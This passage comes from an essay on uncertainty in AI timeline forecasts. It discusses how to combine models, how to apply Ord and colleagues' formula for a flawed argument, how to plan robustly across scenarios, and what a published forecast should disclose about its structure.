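| AC needs a new training method | 20% | 10% |

The average is

0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 49%

A forecast that combines several models should average their probabilities rather than their dates. If one model puts AC in 2028 and another puts it in the 2040s, the average date is in the late 2030s, which is unlikely under both models.

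The 49% assumes that one of the three models is right. If the forecaster allows a 20% chance that none of them is, the three models contribute 0.8 × 49%, or about 39%. The remaining 20% could add anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so the overall chance lies between 39% and 59%. Choosing a number within that range is another adjustment by judgment, because no model in the table can supply it.

Thompson and Smith make a more general objection. A forecaster can spread probability over a range of values for a parameter because a parameter is a number, but a model is a whole function, and it isn't clear how to spread probability over all possible functions. It also isn't clear why a mixture of imperfect models should resemble the truth.

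Thompson and Smith also argue that a slightly wrong model can give very wrong answers. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a tiny error in the starting conditions can grow into a huge error in the forecast, which is called the butterfly effect. They describe a similar problem with tiny errors in the equations, which they call the hawkmoth effect. AI timeline models mostly consist of growth equations that are not obviously chaotic, so this result may not apply to them. But small structural changes can still greatly alter their forecasts. In the earlier calculation with Kwa's model, slightly lowering the ceiling on automation meant that AI never reached 99%.

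Weather forecasters can weight models by their past accuracy, but AI forecasters have no past arrivals of AC to check against, so their weights are opinions. An average is still useful if the forecaster publishes the separate results beside it. Readers who think the third model deserves 60% of the weight can then work out their own answer, which they couldn't do from the 49% alone.

### The chance that the argument is unsound

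Sometimes there is only one model, or all the models share the assumption in doubt. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula for this case. They were interested in very unlikely disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

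A risk model provides only the first probability on the right, the chance of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Suppose a model gives a 1% risk, there is a 20% chance that the model is unsound, and the risk would be 10% in that case. The overall risk is

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.028

or 2.8%. More than two thirds of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The result depends heavily on the risk in that case:

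| Risk in the model | Risk if the model is unsound | Overall risk, with a 20% chance that it is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 42% |

The formula matters most when a model gives a tiny probability, because even a small chance of error can then account for most of the overall probability. For example, Thorstad's estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI was 0.00002%. If the reasoning behind this figure had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case were Carlsmith's 5%, the overall risk would be 0.05%, or 2,500 times as high. Anyone who publishes such a small number needs to be extremely sure of the argument as a whole, as well as of each step.

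A 20% chance of a serious fault is not a pessimistic guess for an AI forecasting model. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. AI forecasting models seem to do worse, judging by the interpolation bug in the *AI 2027* model and the fixed exponents in the Full Takeoff Model.

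To estimate the chance more carefully, Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. By "adequate" they mean accurate enough for the question, since every model is wrong in some respect. Their examples show how different the failures can be:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
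- **Model:** In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear bomb understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

For an AI timeline model, the theory might be that effective compute determines what AI can do. The model includes choices such as a logistic curve for automation, and the interpolation bug is an example of a calculation error. If the theory, model and calculation have a 95%, 90% and 94% chance of being good enough, the whole argument has about an 80% chance. Someone can therefore be fairly confident about every part and still arrive at the 20% in the example.

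An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. A safety study for an American collider put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The collider had run for five years before other researchers noticed that the argument ignored an important bias, which is that nobody would be left to observe a planet's destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower, below one in a trillion. The formula allows for this because it uses the risk *given* a flaw instead of assuming that a flaw makes disaster certain.

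The risk if the model is unsound is the hardest number to estimate, but working backwards from a decision can help. Suppose a government would act on any risk above 2%, and its model gives a risk of 1% but has a 20% chance of being unsound. The overall risk is then above 2% only if the risk given an unsound model is above 6%. Officials only have to decide whether that second risk is above or below 6%, which is easier than choosing an exact value.

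The formula can also show how little weight people give a model. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports the results of entering forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into an interactive model that Epoch AI released in 2023. With inputs from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. For the experts in the tournament, the figures were 65% and 16%.

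If the superforecasters' answers were consistent, they could have given the model at most about a 7% chance of being sound, since 53% of anything higher would exceed 3.75%. For the experts, the limit is about 25%. But the tournament supplied only some of the model's inputs, so the forecasters may have doubted the other inputs rather than the structure, or their answers may have been inconsistent. Either way, quoting the 53% as "the superforecasters' view" would be badly misleading.

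A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. If both arguments give a 1% risk and each has a 20% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 4%, and the overall risk falls from 2.8% to about 1.4%. Most AI timeline models have too much in common for this calculation to apply.

### Scenarios and robust plans

In a 2026 report for the research organisation RAND that reviews forecasts of human-level AI, Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners rely less on a single date or probability and use forecasts to choose scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for the early arrival of human-level AI in the same way. A good plan then has to work reasonably well in several scenarios.

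An invented example shows what this can achieve. The numbers are the total costs of three plans, including any damage that the plan fails to prevent:

| Plan | Advanced AI in 2028 | In 2035 | In 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Build expertise and testing capacity now | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| Take emergency measures now | 20 | 25 | 40 |

Building capacity is the best plan only if AI arrives in 2035, but it is never far from the best. It also has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of AI in 2028 is between about 8% and 39%, no matter how the remaining probability is divided among the other dates. Forecasters who disagree about that chance by a factor of four can therefore support the same plan.

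Planners still need a rough probability, however. At 5%, waiting might be better, and at 60%, emergency measures might be. Planners also use a rough probability when they choose the columns, since they leave out scenarios they consider too unlikely. So scenarios make a decision less sensitive to the exact probability, but they can't completely replace a probability estimate.

Sarma and colleagues say that investing in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and ways of tracking progress makes sense on almost any timeline. For policies that depend on the timeline, they suggest events that should prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. They don't want these events to trigger fixed responses, because it is hard to know in advance what a milestone will mean. They concede that much of the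 preparation would come too late under the shortest timelines. If the November forecasts are right, measures that a government can carry out in a few months matter most.

Another of their recommendations, to make forecasts conditional on particular policies, makes structure *more* important. They say that officials make little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a policy would change it. The recommendation is sensible, but it requires a model that responds correctly to interventions. The tuned model from the first section got the date right but responded incorrectly to interventions.

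For that reason, the report's most useful part may be its call for independent stress-testing. It proposes that outside researchers replicate influential models, build rival models with different structures, and keep a shared record of the assumptions in each. Red teams would look for futures in which the predictions fail. The testers should be independent of the companies whose progress they are forecasting. Much of this need not be expensive, as titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model showed.

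### Can doubt go too far?

One could object that all this doubt makes models useless. Every model has unknown faults, any correction for them may also be faulty, and a critic can always ask for another correction. Officials who prefer to do nothing could use the same reasoning to dismiss any forecast they dislike.

In the formula from Ord and colleagues, as the chance that a model is sound falls to zero, the overall probability moves towards the probability given that the model is unsound, and no further. Someone who completely rejects a model is left with whatever they would have believed without it, and that belief also needs a defence. The possibility that the model is wrong doesn't by itself justify putting the risk at either zero or 100%.

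Ord and colleagues also apply the objection to their own method. Doubt about their correction makes it smaller but does not cancel it. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion and their method raises it to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's figure is right, the average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

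Errors in a model can make its forecast date either too early or too late. Extreme risk estimates are different. If a model gives a very low risk, almost any mistake means that the real risk is higher, as Ord and colleagues point out, and the reverse holds for a very high one. Bio Anchors now looks about twenty years too late, while the first *AI 2027* model gave dates that were too early because of errors its creators later acknowledged. A government that delays because a forecast of 2027 may be too early should also consider that a forecast of 2035 may be too late.

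*Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on risk assessment, compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that doing nothing is also a choice. Refusing to estimate a risk therefore doesn't avoid the decision, and people have to make it using the rough and disputed probabilities available.

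This argument could justify too much, because if a tiny chance of catastrophe requires action, someone could forbid almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of many estimates, though not of Thorstad's. Sarma and colleagues warn that precautions also have downsides that are easy to overlook, since rules can favour large companies over small ones and nobody can count the research that never took place. Doubt about a model doesn't settle which policy is best, so people have to compare the harm from too much precaution with the harm from too little.

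Some models should be ignored. A detailed weather model can produce a forecast for this date next year, but that forecast is less informative than the average weather for the time of year. Thompson and Smith call it nonsense to use a misleading forecast just because it is the best available. A model is worth using if it improves on a simpler alternative for the decision at hand. For AI timelines, the alternative might be extending a recent trend by hand. A commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepted that some hedging against unknown errors is wise, but thought building a probabilistic model is still better than not building one. That seems right for a model that makes its assumptions easier to criticise, even when the date it predicts is unreliable.

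### What a published model should state

Most of the problems in this section are easier to handle if the modellers publish a short statement about structure alongside the forecast. It should include:

1. The endpoint as an event that people could observe, and the conditions on the forecast, such as "no deliberate slowdown".
2. The main variables and feedbacks that the model leaves out, and what each omission assumes.
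3. The equations that affect the result most, and the results with at least one plausible rival for each.
4. The code, data, equations and input paths that the model shares with any other model its creators cite in support.
5. The model's own output beside the forecasters' final view, with the size of each adjustment and the reason for it.
6. The chance that the outcome falls outside the published range because the structure is wrong, and whether the range already allows for this.
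7. An observation that would count against the structure instead of just changing a parameter, and the date by which it could be available.
8. The version and settings behind the forecast, and who outside the team has checked the code.
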